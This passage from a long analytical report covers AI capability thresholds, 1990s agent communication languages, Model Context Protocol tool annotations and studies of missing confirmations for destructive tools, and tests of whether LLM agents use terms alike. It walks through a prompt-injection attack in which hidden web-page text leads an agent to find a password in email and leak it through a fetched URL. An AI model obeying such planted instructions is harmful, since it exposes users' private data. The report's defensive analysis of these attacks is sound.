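Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's frequent revisions and think the industry should not settle on one approach too early. The company's record supports this view. Anthropic has published eight versions of its policy since 2023. One threshold, AI R&D-4, covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out this capability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with one based on the speed of AI progress. It also added sabotage by models as a category. A legislature that had copied the original levels into law in 2023 would have needed to amend them repeatedly.

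But a company that defines its own threshold can also move it when a model gets close. Mowshowitz expects developers to do this whenever exceeding it seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model below the threshold seems dangerous. He thinks they have mostly made good decisions so far. Even so, outsiders would be relying on the company's judgment, which the thresholds were meant to make less necessary.

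The argument for one public scale is that developers share the risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that durably reducing the danger of losing control of AI will probably require common technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. She thinks nobody is ready to write them, because companies' claims are too imprecise to verify and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. She wants companies and outside investigators to first publish much more of their evidence, so that scientists and competitors can draw their own conclusions.

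The first parts of IEC 61508 came out 17 years after HSE's first booklet on microprocessors. AI developers may not have that long, but they could standardise some of their tests sooner than their thresholds. If Anthropic and OpenAI gave novices the same laboratory tasks, with and without a model, and reported the results in the same form, a regulator could apply either company's threshold to either company's model. But the most informative results on biological weapons might also help an attacker, so the companies might have to share them only with evaluators and governments.

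## Agent languages of the 1990s

Researchers began designing a common language for software agents around 1990, decades before agents ran on language models. A program of the 1990s could use only the terms its programmer had given it, so developers had to agree in advance on what messages between their agents meant. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, write their capability thresholds for people, who can argue about the wording.

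The American defence research agency DARPA began the Knowledge Sharing Effort around that time, with dozens of researchers from universities and industry. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) describes how the project divided the problem. Programs used different notations, so the researchers proposed translating between them through a logical notation called KIF. Programs also used terms differently, so a Stanford group built tools for writing and publishing ontologies. Agents also needed a way to ask questions, share information and make requests, so the project created KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language.

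### One message

In this illustrative KQML message, a program that monitors a chemical tank answers a question from the program that controls the pumps.

```
(tell
  :sender       tank-monitor
  :receiver     pump-controller
  :in-reply-to  query12
  :content      risk(tank7, high)
  :language     Prolog
  :ontology     plant-safety)
```

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `tell` | Names the speech act, here an assertion |
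| `sender`, `receiver` | Identify the two agents |
| `in-reply-to` | Links the answer to the controller's question |
| `content` | Holds the statement itself |
| `language` | Names the notation of the content |
| `ontology` | Names the set of definitions behind "risk" and "high" |

A speech act is something one does by speaking, such as asserting, asking or promising. KQML's designers took the idea from philosophy and used it to separate what an agent is doing from what the message is about. The same statement about tank 7 could then appear in an assertion or in a question.

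KQML software passed the content along without interpreting it. Agents could therefore use any notation, but the software could not check whether the controller had the `plant-safety` ontology, let alone whether the controller applied "high" as the monitor did.

For its first few years KQML had only an informal description. Labrou and Finin later defined it formally. Under their definition, an agent could use `tell` only if it knew that the receiver wanted the answer, so the monitor could reply to a question but could not volunteer a safety warning. Labrou and colleagues suggest adding another speech act, `proactive-tell`, to allow this.

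### What "inform" meant

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards association registered in Geneva, wanted a more rigorous language. Its members included British Telecom, France Télécom and Siemens. FIPA adopted KQML's syntax to make switching easier, but it defined every speech act in formal logic. Its equivalent of `tell` was `inform`. According to FIPA (2002), an agent that informs another agent of a statement

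- believes that the statement is true,
- intends the receiver to believe it too, and
- does not already believe that the receiver knows whether it is true.

The formal version, for a sender i, a receiver j and a statement φ, is:

precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

intended effect: Bⱼφ

B stands for "believes". Bifⱼφ means the receiver already believes φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means the receiver at least considers one of them likely. The sender must therefore believe φ and not believe that the receiver has a view on it.

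The tank monitor may send its message only if it believes the risk is high. The controller may then infer that the monitor believes this and wants to be believed, but does not have to agree. The FIPA standard does not cover agents that have a reason to be insincere.

The last condition also rules out some useful messages. A monitor that believes the controller already knows about the danger is not allowed to inform it again, and a seller's agent is not allowed to repeat an agreed price to close a deal.

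### Singh's objection

In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes. Suppose a plant's monitor reports a high risk when a tank is safe. The standard requires agents to report only what they believe, so the monitor complied if a faulty sensor misled it, but not if it "knew" the tank was safe. The message is identical in both cases, so the plant's owner cannot tell whether the monitor complied.

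Access to an agent's program may not be enough to determine what the agent believes. Most programs have no list called "beliefs" that one could check for the word "raining" to decide whether the agent believes it is raining. Singh argues in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that under existing theories one could not uniquely determine an agent's beliefs even if one knew every detail of its construction.

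Michael Wooldridge, another agent researcher, agreed about the problem in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999). He wrote that testing whether a message has the right form is trivial, but that nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to programs. He proposed a stricter definition of knowledge: a program knows something if it is true in every possible situation in which the program has its current internal state. A developer could then prove from the code that an agent obeys the rule for `inform`. A company could check its own agents this way, but a customer rarely has the code of a stranger's agent.

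### Public commitments

Singh instead defined a message by what it publicly commits the sender to. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they meant by it. Similarly, an agent that informs another of something is committed to its being true, and one that promises something is committed to bringing it about. The sender is also committed to being sincere, that is, to believing what it says, though others can seldom check this.

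Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, give the general form of a commitment. A debtor owes a creditor some result if a condition is met. Suppose a shop's agent offers a factory's agent a gas detector for £200:

commitment(shop, factory, £200 paid by Friday, detector delivered within three days of payment)

| Event | What it does to the commitment |
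|---|---|
| The shop sends the offer | Creates it, though the shop owes nothing yet |
| Friday passes without payment | Ends it, and nobody is at fault |
| The factory pays on Thursday | Triggers it, so the shop must deliver by Sunday |
| The detector arrives on Saturday | Fulfils it |
| Nothing has arrived by the end of Sunday | Breaks it |

An auditor could establish all of this from the messages, the bank record and the delivery record, without seeing either agent's code. The deadline is essential because without one the shop could always claim the detector was still on its way.

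The tank monitor's message works the same way. Sending it commits the monitor to the claim that the risk is high. The owner can check that claim against the pressure log, but only if the `plant-safety` ontology gives a test for "high", such as a pressure above 8 bar. The commitment shows who is responsible for a false message, but the operational definition has to come from the ontology.

Commitments also have difficulties. If the shop withdraws its offer just as the factory pays, the messages cross, and each agent's record may support a different view of what the shop owes. Chopra has worked on rules to prevent such disagreements. Frank Dignum, one of his co-authors, points out that a commitment does not determine how an agent will behave, so an institution may have to enforce it. Chopra replies that an institution must know who broke a commitment before it can decide on a penalty.

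Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis doubt that every assertion is a kind of promise. They argue that a statement ought to be true in the same sense that meat "ought to be ready" after 90 minutes in the oven. It is normally a reliable sign, but no one has taken on an obligation. For risk warnings the practical difference may be small, since on either view one would want to know how often the monitor's warnings are right.

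In about 2001 FIPA invited proposals that did not depend on agents' mental states. Jones and Marco Colombetti responded, but FIPA kept its original approach. Ten years later Chopra and eight colleagues agreed that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open systems, in which independent parties supply the agents. The group was not neutral, since it included Singh, Jones and Colombetti.

### Why the standard did not spread

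In the spring of 1998, Labrou and colleagues knew of no published, deployed system that was described as using FIPA's language. FIPA finished the standard in 2002, but agents never became the general way of building software that their supporters had hoped for.

The untestable definitions were a fault, but there is little evidence that they deterred many people. KQML started with no formal definitions, yet it attracted more users than any other agent language of its time. Labrou and colleagues expected most programmers to follow their intuitive understanding of the speech acts, and thought the dispute over meaning mattered much less in practice than it seemed.

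Labrou and Finin had a simpler explanation for why different versions of KQML generally could not work together. Research groups gained nothing from making their agents compatible. There was also no shared service where an agent could register or find others, so every project built its own. Labrou and Finin had a stake in KQML and may have preferred to blame circumstances rather than its design, but they knew the systems of the time well, which makes this the best-supported explanation. FIPA also had no power to impose a common language, whereas regulators make every manufacturer of TCAS II use the same collision avoidance logic.

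The problems of these languages are now often blamed on the effort of writing formal ontologies. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, blame the overhead, and Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, say that handcrafted ontologies made the languages rigid and hard to scale. Neither paper gives figures. But ontologies have succeeded elsewhere. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025), in *Fetch.ai*, mention SNOMED CT, which standardises terms for diagnoses and treatments, and Schema.org, which websites use to label products and events. People were evidently willing to do the work an ontology required when they got something in return, such as better treatment by search engines.

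Fleming and colleagues also complain that FIPA's ontology field was only a label, with no mechanism for reconciling two ontologies. This is slightly overstated, because FIPA (2000) specified an experimental service in which a special agent could translate between ontologies. In one of its scenarios, an agent in the United States asks for an equivalent of an ontology called `car-product`. The translating agent names a French one, `voiture`, and the American agent then tells its French counterpart that the two match. But the service was optional, somebody had to supply the mapping first, and FIPA warned that translation was "in general very difficult and not always possible". Bailin and Truszkowski's *Ontology negotiation between intelligent information agents* proposes a way for agents with different ontologies to negotiate instead. The lack of a dependable method was a serious gap, but it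 probably deterred few users, because most agents from different makers could not exchange messages anyway.

The web offered a simpler option. A company could request a price from another company's computer through a web interface without any theory of belief. Labrou and colleagues warned in 1999 that agent languages had developed apart from the main internet standards and that no major company had shown interest in them. This supports the explanation, although nobody has compared similar projects that used agent languages with those that used web interfaces.

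Wooldridge and colleagues think the agents were not useful enough. Computers were too weak, and programs could not infer what people wanted. A human assistant knows not to book a nine-hour stopover in Moscow to save £10, but users of early agents would have had to spell out every such preference. Developers also ignored agent platforms that did not fit their usual tools. Three of the five authors work for Fetch.ai, which offers a platform meant to solve that last problem, so they have a reason to stress it. Still, if there were few useful agents, there was little demand for a language for them to share.

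### Eighteen current protocols

Agents built on language models have revived that demand. In April 2026 Yuan and colleagues published a survey of 18 protocols for these agents, rating each on nine features grouped under transport, syntax and meaning.

Thirteen of the 18 protocols fully specify how messages travel, and most define the format of a request. But more than half give an agent little or no explicit way to ask what another agent meant. The few exceptions include Google's A2A and two less well-known protocols, Agora and PXP.

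The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to tools, got the lowest rating on all three features related to meaning. An MCP tool called `book_flight` can require a date and a destination, and software can reject a request that lacks them. But the protocol doesn't ensure that the agent interprets a booking the same way the tool implements it. If a user asks for a flight to Springfield, the language model may ask which Springfield, or it may guess. MCP lets a tool's provider label the tool as destructive, but no shared ontology defines the label.

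The ratings are judgements based mainly on the official specifications, not on tests of working agents. One entry, CrowdES, was rated as having little or no support for any of the nine features, so it may not belong in a survey of communication protocols.

Developers fill the gap with prompts and custom code, so the meaning of a message depends on the language model and on whoever wrote its instructions. This is in one respect a step back from the 1990s languages, because a draft of the FIPA standard (2000) required every agent to be able to reply `not-understood`, for example when it did not recognise the ontology named in a message.

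### Can language models do without ontologies?

Agents may no longer need as much formal agreement. Wooldridge and colleagues consider language models extremely good at picking up the nuances of what people want, which removes much of the difficulty that held back early agents. A model can also match "voiture" to "car" without a translation service. FIPA described two aircraft databases that used different labels for a part's name, "name" in one and "nomenclature" in the other. Programs needed a mapping between the two, but a language model could probably infer it from a few entries.

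Fleming and colleagues at Cisco, who want to add a layer for shared meaning to agent protocols, tested how much formal definitions still help. They gave models ambiguous general-knowledge questions and incomplete flight requests. A model either guessed, decided for itself whether to ask a question in ordinary language, or checked the request against a schema, which formally lists the details needed and their possible values. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right.

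| | Guessing | Ordinary language | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| Incomplete flight requests | 0% | 67% | 72% |

For flights, ordinary language did nearly as well as the schema, with a gap of about three requests out of only 57. When the researchers hid the list of airlines from the model but kept the rest of the procedure, accuracy stayed at 72%, so the model did not need the list to notice that the user had not chosen an airline. The schema did reduce the number of model calls per request from about three to one.

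On a smaller sample of general-knowledge questions, however, hiding the list of possible readings cut accuracy from 51% to 35%, barely better than guessing. Formal definitions therefore still helped, but somebody has to write out the possible readings in advance, the same kind of work that ontologies required. The researchers ran the test only once, and it was easier than real life because every clarifying question got a correct answer.

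Risk terms probably resemble the general-knowledge questions more than the flight requests. A flight request that omits the airline is visibly incomplete, but "the risk is high" looks complete. The tank monitor might use "high" for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a rupture while the controller takes it to mean 1 in 10. Neither agent would have a reason to reply `not-understood`. Someone would therefore have to test both agents on the same cases, or certify them, before the plant relied on the word.

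## Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a host, the application that runs an agent, to servers, the programs that offer the agent tools. Tool annotations are labels that describe how a tool behaves, such as whether it can destroy data. In a March 2026 blog post, MCP's maintainers call the annotations "a basic risk vocabulary". A FIPA message could name an ontology that defined its terms, but MCP defines each annotation in only a sentence or two.

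### Four hints and one file

A host gets a list of tools from each server. Every entry has a name and a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts, and most have a description. Since March 2025, the server's author has also been able to add a display title and up to four yes-or-no labels called hints.

Suppose an agent is tidying the files on a user's laptop, and a server provides a tool called `delete_file`. The table contains paraphrased definitions from the Model Context Protocol schema and shows how they apply to this tool.

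| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Correct value for `delete_file` | What a host could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | False | Ask the user before running it |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy things, not just add them | True | True | Show a warning that lists the files |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | True | Try again after a lost connection |
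| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, such as websites | True | False | Skip extra checks for untrusted content in the result |

The second and third hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. A tool can be both destructive and safe to repeat, because deleting a file that is already gone does no more harm. (If the user has saved a new file under the same name in the meantime, a second call would delete that too.)

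The defaults are cautious. If `delete_file` has no hints, the host should assume the worst for all four, which is right for the first two and too pessimistic for the others. It should assume the same about an unlabelled `list_files`, so the user may have to approve a harmless action.

A host that follows the defaults already treats unlabeled tools as destructive, so adding a "destructive" label has no effect. Only labels that mark a tool as safer can change the host's behavior, and a malicious author would fake those labels.

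Honest tool authors may also apply the hints differently. The schema describes a read-only tool as one that doesn't modify "its environment". Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, adds that such a tool doesn't create, update or delete data "in any system". Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface* describes a similar hint, for tools that web pages offer to agents, as meaning that the tool does not modify "any state". Suppose a search tool charges the user's account a penny per query. It doesn't change the user's files, so its author might call it read-only under the first definition, but it changes an account balance, so it doesn't meet the other two.

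The maintainers admit that "external" is also ambiguous. It could mean anything beyond the user's computer or anything beyond the company's network, so one author might label a search of the company's internal wiki open-world while another labels it closed.

### Is a stranger's label worth anything?

MCP's designers disagreed from the start about how hosts should treat tool annotations from untrusted servers. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, reviewed the original proposal and wondered how a host could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who had written the proposal, argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. A malicious server could label `delete_file` read-only, and a host that relied on the label might run the tool without asking the user.

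As a compromise, the Model Context Protocol calls every annotation a hint. Its specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each host decides which servers to trust. A company that runs its own servers knows who wrote the labels and can base its rules on them. The same labels on a server downloaded from the internet are at best informative.

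According to the maintainers, most hosts treat installing a server as a sign of trust and make no further distinctions. A user who installs a stranger's server therefore vouches for all its annotations, probably without knowing that they exist. Nobody has to check an annotation before it reaches the host, whereas a manufacturer who sells a valve for a SIL 3 function can often show an independent certificate.

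### What would a host do differently?

By March 2026 contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. The maintainers responded with five questions, which they describe as tentative, to ask of each proposal.

The maintainers first ask what a host would do differently because of a new label. If the answer is nothing, the label probably doesn't belong in the protocol. One maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, said of an early draft that it wasn't clear to him "exactly how a client would behave differently", where "client" means the host's side of the connection. All four existing hints pass this test, at least on paper, since the maintainers can name an action for each.

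They also ask whether the label is useful when the server that supplies it isn't trusted. A false title does little harm, but nobody should skip a confirmation because an unknown server has labelled its tool read-only.

Some labels may not need to be in the protocol. MCP already has a field for developers' own labels, and a company that writes both the host and the server can use it immediately. It can also test an idea there before proposing it for the protocol. Other companies' hosts won't recognise a private label, however, so the field doesn't work for terms that everyone needs to share.

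Another question is whether the label helps a host reason about several tools at once.

Finally, the maintainers ask whether the label is a hint, which informs a decision, or a contract, which enforces one. They consider a label a contract if it is valuable only when true, and a contract belongs in access controls or in the software that runs the tool. Suppose a bank needs a guarantee that its agent can't send customer records to outsiders. A "cannot send data" label would fail the first time a tool's author got it wrong, so the bank should block the network connection instead. But a label that makes the host show a warning is still useful if a few authors forget to add it.

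By this standard, `readOnlyHint` looks like a contract. Its main use is to let a host skip the confirmation, which is safe only if the label is true. The maintainers say hosts should rely on the hint only for servers they trust, and should leave real guarantees to stronger controls such as sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. This is sensible, but it means the hint is most useful to people who have other reasons to trust the tool.

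### Two read-only tools that leak email

Tools that are safe individually can be dangerous together, even if every label is true. The programmer Simon Willison calls three abilities that together make data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": reading private data, reading content that a stranger may have written, and sending information out.

Suppose an agent has two tools, `search_emails` and `fetch_page`, and both are correctly labelled read-only.

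1. The user asks the agent to summarise a web page.
2. The page contains hidden text instructing the agent to find an email with a password in it, and then to fetch an address on the attacker's website that ends with that password.
3. The language model can't reliably tell this text from the user's instructions, so it may search the emails and fetch the address.
4. The attacker reads the password in the website's log of requests.

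Neither tool modified anything, so a host that automatically approves read-only tools would never have asked the user for approval. Value at Risk has a similar problem, since two bonds can each have a VaR of zero but a combined VaR of £1 million.

Researchers have demonstrated a theft of this kind with a malicious calendar event, an MCP server that read the calendar, and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. The maintainers point out that the code tool was the crucial part and would have been just as dangerous if built into the host. But MCP makes such combinations easy, because people routinely use tools from several servers at once.

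The developer of `search_emails` can't know what other tools the agent will have, so no label on that tool alone can settle how risky it is. The host has access to the full set. Once an open-world tool has run, the host could treat everything afterwards as contaminated and require approval for any tool that might send data out. `openWorldHint` provides part of the information needed for this, and several of the open proposals would add labels for the rest. Those labels would still describe only what the tools can do, so the host would also need a description of the agent's plan to determine how the agent intends to use them.

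### The proposals in late 2026

The protocol included none of the new labels at the end of November 2026. The July revision was the largest since the protocol's launch, according to its announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no change to the four hints. The protocol's index of accepted and final proposals also contained nothing on tool annotations on 28 November.

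An interest group, which can only make recommendations, is supposed to make the proposals consistent with each other. Its founding document, the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dates from April 2026 and names facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI. It mentions six competing proposals, lists four drafts for discussion and gives the meeting schedule as "TBD". In late November, the Model Context Protocol website still showed the same mission and open questions. The group may have done more than this suggests, because the protocol's rules for groups require working groups, but not interest groups, to publish reports.

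One of its open questions is whether a tool's label should be able to change between calls. A tool that runs database commands is harmless when the agent looks up an address and destructive when the agent deletes a table, but for now it has one fixed set of hints. The group also has to choose between a few well-defined hints and a richer vocabulary. People who build autonomous agents tend to find confirmations a nuisance and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more labels.

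The protocol is unlikely to gain a new hint soon. The November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets the next release for 30 March 2027 and doesn't list tool annotations as a priority. Proposals outside the listed priorities wait longer and must meet "a higher bar for justification". Everything in the March release must be final by mid-January, according to the protocol's release schedule.

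The roadmap does mention a different set of annotations, which describe the intended audience and priority of a piece of content. Most developers haven't adopted them, and the maintainers may withdraw them if they don't prove useful. Since July, a feature has to spend at least twelve months on a public list of deprecated features before the maintainers remove it, so others who use a term can find out that it will be removed.

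### How many tools have labels

Most tools have no annotations, according to Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*. Afsar took a random sample of 400 servers from the protocol's official registry and tried to start each one once, without fixing anything or supplying passwords. The 195 servers that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations.

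Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and the other 122 had none, so authors seem to decide whether to annotate for a whole server rather than tool by tool.

Annotations look more common in samples of well-known servers. Afsar applied the same method to a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers and found that 41.5% of their tools had no annotations. The random sample covered only servers that run on the user's own computer and come from one software repository, npm, so it left out more than two thirds of the registry.

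All 2,766 tools had input descriptions in a valid format. Hosts can check the format automatically and reject a tool with an invalid one, whereas a tool with no hints works as well as one with all four. Afsar did not test whether the hints were true.

### Each side expects the other to ask

A missing label would do little harm if the agent still needed the user's approval before deleting a file. The specification recommends that hosts ask for confirmation so that a person can always refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require this. The server can also ask the user a question through the host. If the host can't show the question, the specification leaves open whether the server should go ahead or refuse.

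Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined both sides by reading source code. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models classified a sample of 366 tools, and a third settled their disagreements. Two people then checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58. They counted fewer tools as destructive than the models did because they considered a few of the actions reversible or harmless.

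| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the language model can give itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't show the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person agrees | 0.5% |

The first two rows add up to 90% of destructive tools with no confirmation by the server (plausible range 82% to 95%). The split between the two rows is much less certain.

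Yao and colleagues then traced what 41 popular open-source hosts do when an agent calls a tool. Thirty-two have no approval step by default. Sixteen of these are developer toolkits, most of which let developers add an approval step, so their makers may reasonably expect developers to do it. The other 16 are among the study's 25 finished applications, and an ordinary user may never look for an approval setting.

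A destructive label changed nothing on 39 of the 41 hosts. Seven of them ask before ordinary tool calls whether or not the tool has the label, which is close to what the cautious defaults were meant to produce. The other 32 don't ask either way. Of the remaining two hosts, Codex CLI uses the annotations to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code uses a language model. The read-only hint has a little more influence, since VS Code, one of the seven, doesn't ask before calling tools with that label. The maintainers describe confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations, but even that use is rare among these hosts.

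Some server developers leave out a confirmation because they expect the host application to provide one. The developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS wrote that it skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server has a tool that deletes a whole database. The tool is meant to show the user a confirmation prompt first, but it goes ahead if the host can't display the prompt. Two of the applications, Cline and LibreChat, can't display it by default and don't require approval themselves, so an agent could delete the database without anyone's approval. Lewis's conventions depend on people having correct expectations about each other, and here the server's author expects a check that the host doesn't make.

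### The cost of asking

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools in their sample with each of the 25 applications. After weighting the tools to represent the registry, they found that the action would go ahead without any enforced approval in 60.7% of the pairings.

Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure to 47.5%. That is almost exactly the result one would expect if those seven never let a destructive tool run without approval, although the researchers had to rely on the products' documentation. The percentages count pairings, so an application's popularity doesn't affect its weight.

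The researchers then calculated the effect of requiring approval for any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, which is close to what the protocol's defaults already imply. The share of unapproved pairings would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%, because the rule covers destructive tools with no label as well as those labeled accurately. Enabling every application to show servers' questions would help much less, leaving 56.7% unapproved, because so few servers send them.

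The remaining 5.4% are tools that the researchers considered destructive but whose authors had apparently labelled safe. Some authors may have been careless or dishonest, but others may have meant something different by "destructive". The protocol contrasts "destructive" changes with "additive" ones, and sending an email only adds a message to someone's inbox. An author could therefore label an email tool non-destructive in good faith, while Yao and colleagues count it as destructive because nobody can unsend the message. Codex CLI handles this case better than the proposed rule. It accepts a non-destructive label only if the tool is also read-only or closed-world, so it would still ask before sending the email.

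The 5.4% is also too low, because the software that picked out possibly destructive tools missed many of them. Including those raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

The rule would also produce many more unnecessary approval requests. The software misclassified some harmless tools as destructive, usually because of their names or descriptions. Users currently have to approve these tools in 32.5% of pairings with the 25 applications, and the rule would raise that to 82.6%.

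Most of the extra questions come from missing labels, because only about one in six of these harmless tools has a label that would exempt it. Even a tool nobody would suspect, such as an unlabelled `list_files`, would trigger a question. If Afsar's sample is typical, at least 58.8% of all tools would trigger questions.

People who have to approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the questions. Yao and colleagues measured whether a person gets to decide, but not whether they pay attention, so the rule could protect users less than the fall to 5.4% suggests. The designers of ACAS X faced the same trade-off and penalized unnecessary alerts in their calculations.

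Server authors could prevent many of these questions by labelling their harmless tools, but they have little reason to because few hosts act on the labels. Hosts in turn have little reason to follow the defaults while most tools are unlabelled, because it would constantly interrupt users. If hosts did follow the defaults, authors would have a reason to label their tools, but also a reason to label a dangerous tool safe, since customers dislike being interrupted.

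Servers could instead refuse to do anything destructive until a person agreed. No destructive tool would then run without approval, but 71% of pairings of a server with an application would end in a refusal. Sometimes the user would already have said yes to the host, but the server doesn't receive the user's answer. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they get a person's approval, so that a server would have to refuse only when nobody had asked the user.

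## Tests of whether language models apply terms alike

Suppose a payments company has one agent that sets policy and another that carries it out, and the first tells the second to "flag high-risk cases". If the first applies "high-risk" to any case that raises a concern and the second applies it only to severe ones, the second will let through many cases that the first would have flagged, even though both appear to be enforcing the same policy. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure and proposes a test that could catch it before the agents start work.

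Two agents built on the same language model may still use a word differently if a developer has trained one of them further, given it different instructions or updated it separately.

### Certifying one word at a time

The method borrows an idea from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who connected a term's meaning for a speaker with the situations in which the speaker would agree or disagree that it applies. This means nobody has to find out what an agent believes, so the method avoids Singh's objection to the agent languages of the 1990s. For each term, the testers follow these steps.

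1. They collect shared events, such as payments or posts, and give each one a public identifier so that anyone can look up the same case.
2. They ask both agents whether the term applies to each event. An agent can answer yes, no or neutral, and every verdict goes into a public ledger that would reveal any tampering.
3. They take the events on which both agents gave a definite answer and count how often the answers contradict each other.
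4. They calculate an upper bound on the true contradiction rate, since a small sample can make two agents look more alike than they are.
5. They certify the term if the bound is within a chosen limit and the agents gave enough definite answers.

The terms that pass form a "certified core". When a decision requires the two agents to agree, they may rely only on words from the core. They can still use other words for exploration and low-stakes messages.

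The upper bound is the standard Wilson bound, where p is the observed contradiction rate, k is the number of comparisons, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

upper bound = [p + z²/(2k) + z × √(p(1 − p)/k + z²/(4k²))] ÷ (1 + z²/k)

For one contradiction in 100 comparisons:

upper bound = (0.01 + 0.0135 + 1.645 × 0.0129) ÷ 1.027 ≈ 0.044

| Contradictions in 100 comparisons | Upper bound | Result with a 5% limit |
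|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | Pass |
| 1 | 4.4% | Pass |
| 2 | 5.9% | Fail |

The test is hard to pass with little data. With fewer than 52 comparisons, a term fails even if the agents never contradict each other. If the true contradiction rate is 2%, well within the limit, the term has about a 40% chance of passing with 100 comparisons and about a 97% chance with 500. Bank supervisors had a similar problem when judging a Value at Risk model from 250 days of results.

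The 5% limit applies to each term separately. If a decision depends on five certified terms, and the agents disagree on each 5% of the time, independently of the others, they will disagree on at least one term in about 23% of cases. Schoenegger and colleagues also point out that two agents might pass the tests for "high" and "risk" but still disagree about "high-risk", so the phrase needs its own test.

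A certificate covers only the two agents that took the test. If agents A and B contradict each other on 5% of events, and so do B and C, A and C could contradict each other on up to 10%, so another agent can't safely adopt the term just because the first two did. A third party can check a certificate by recalculating it from the ledger, but someone has to run the ledger. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest an administrator within a single company, or an agreement between companies when the agents have different owners.

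### Simulated agents and two real ones

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the method on simulated agents with six colour terms. They added random errors, so even two agents that gave the terms identical meanings sometimes contradicted each other.

| Simulated agents | Disagreement with all six terms | Disagreement with certified terms only | Average number of terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
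| Same meanings | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different meanings for some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The method kept disagreement low by removing words. Even agents with identical meanings lost about a third of their vocabulary to random errors. When the meanings were random, 95 of the 100 runs correctly certified no terms, which left the agents with no words they could safely use.

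In another simulation, one agent's use of a term changed after certification. Without retesting, average disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. That was still below 5%, so someone who watched only the average might not have noticed that one term's use had changed. Retesting each term on fresh events caught the change. The term lost its certificate, and disagreement fell back to about 2%.

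Schoenegger and colleagues also sketch a way to recover a lost term. The agent that has given fewer definite verdicts on the term adopts the other agent's interpretation, and both take the test again. This restored some of the vocabulary in the simulation. But the agent that has given more verdicts doesn't necessarily have the better interpretation. If the execution agent has spent a year wrongly flagging only severe cases, this rule could make the policy agent adopt the same mistake.

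In a small test with real language models, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to moderate content in deliberately different ways. They then tested six terms with a limit of 6%. "Benign" and "sensitive" passed, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. On 50 new events, disagreement was 5.3% with all six terms and 2.6% with the two that passed.

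Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% is at most two or three contradictions. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on real models, but it is weak evidence of how much disagreement the procedure would prevent elsewhere. The two agents also could no longer rely on "harmful" or "escalate", the words they most needed, because a moderator can't pass on an urgent case without them.

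### When agreement comes too easily

The contradiction rate can be low even when the agents disagree about most of the cases that matter. Suppose the two agents at the payments company examine 1,000 payments. The policy agent labels 40 of them high-risk, and the execution agent labels only ten of those 40 high-risk.

contradictions = 40 − 10 = 30

contradiction rate = 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%

The upper bound is about 4.0%, so "high-risk" passes with a 5% limit. Yet the execution agent would miss three quarters of the payments that the policy agent would flag. The agents look similar because they agree about 960 ordinary payments. To catch the failure, the sample would need many more borderline and serious cases than the company normally sees.

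Neutral answers can hide a difference too. They don't count as contradictions, and the simulations required both agents to give definite answers on only 10% of the events where either did. An execution agent that answered "neutral" on most of the disputed payments could pass even though it would flag none of them. The company could prevent this by requiring definite answers on more events, or by counting "neutral" as a refusal to flag.

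### Three hundred lines on harassment

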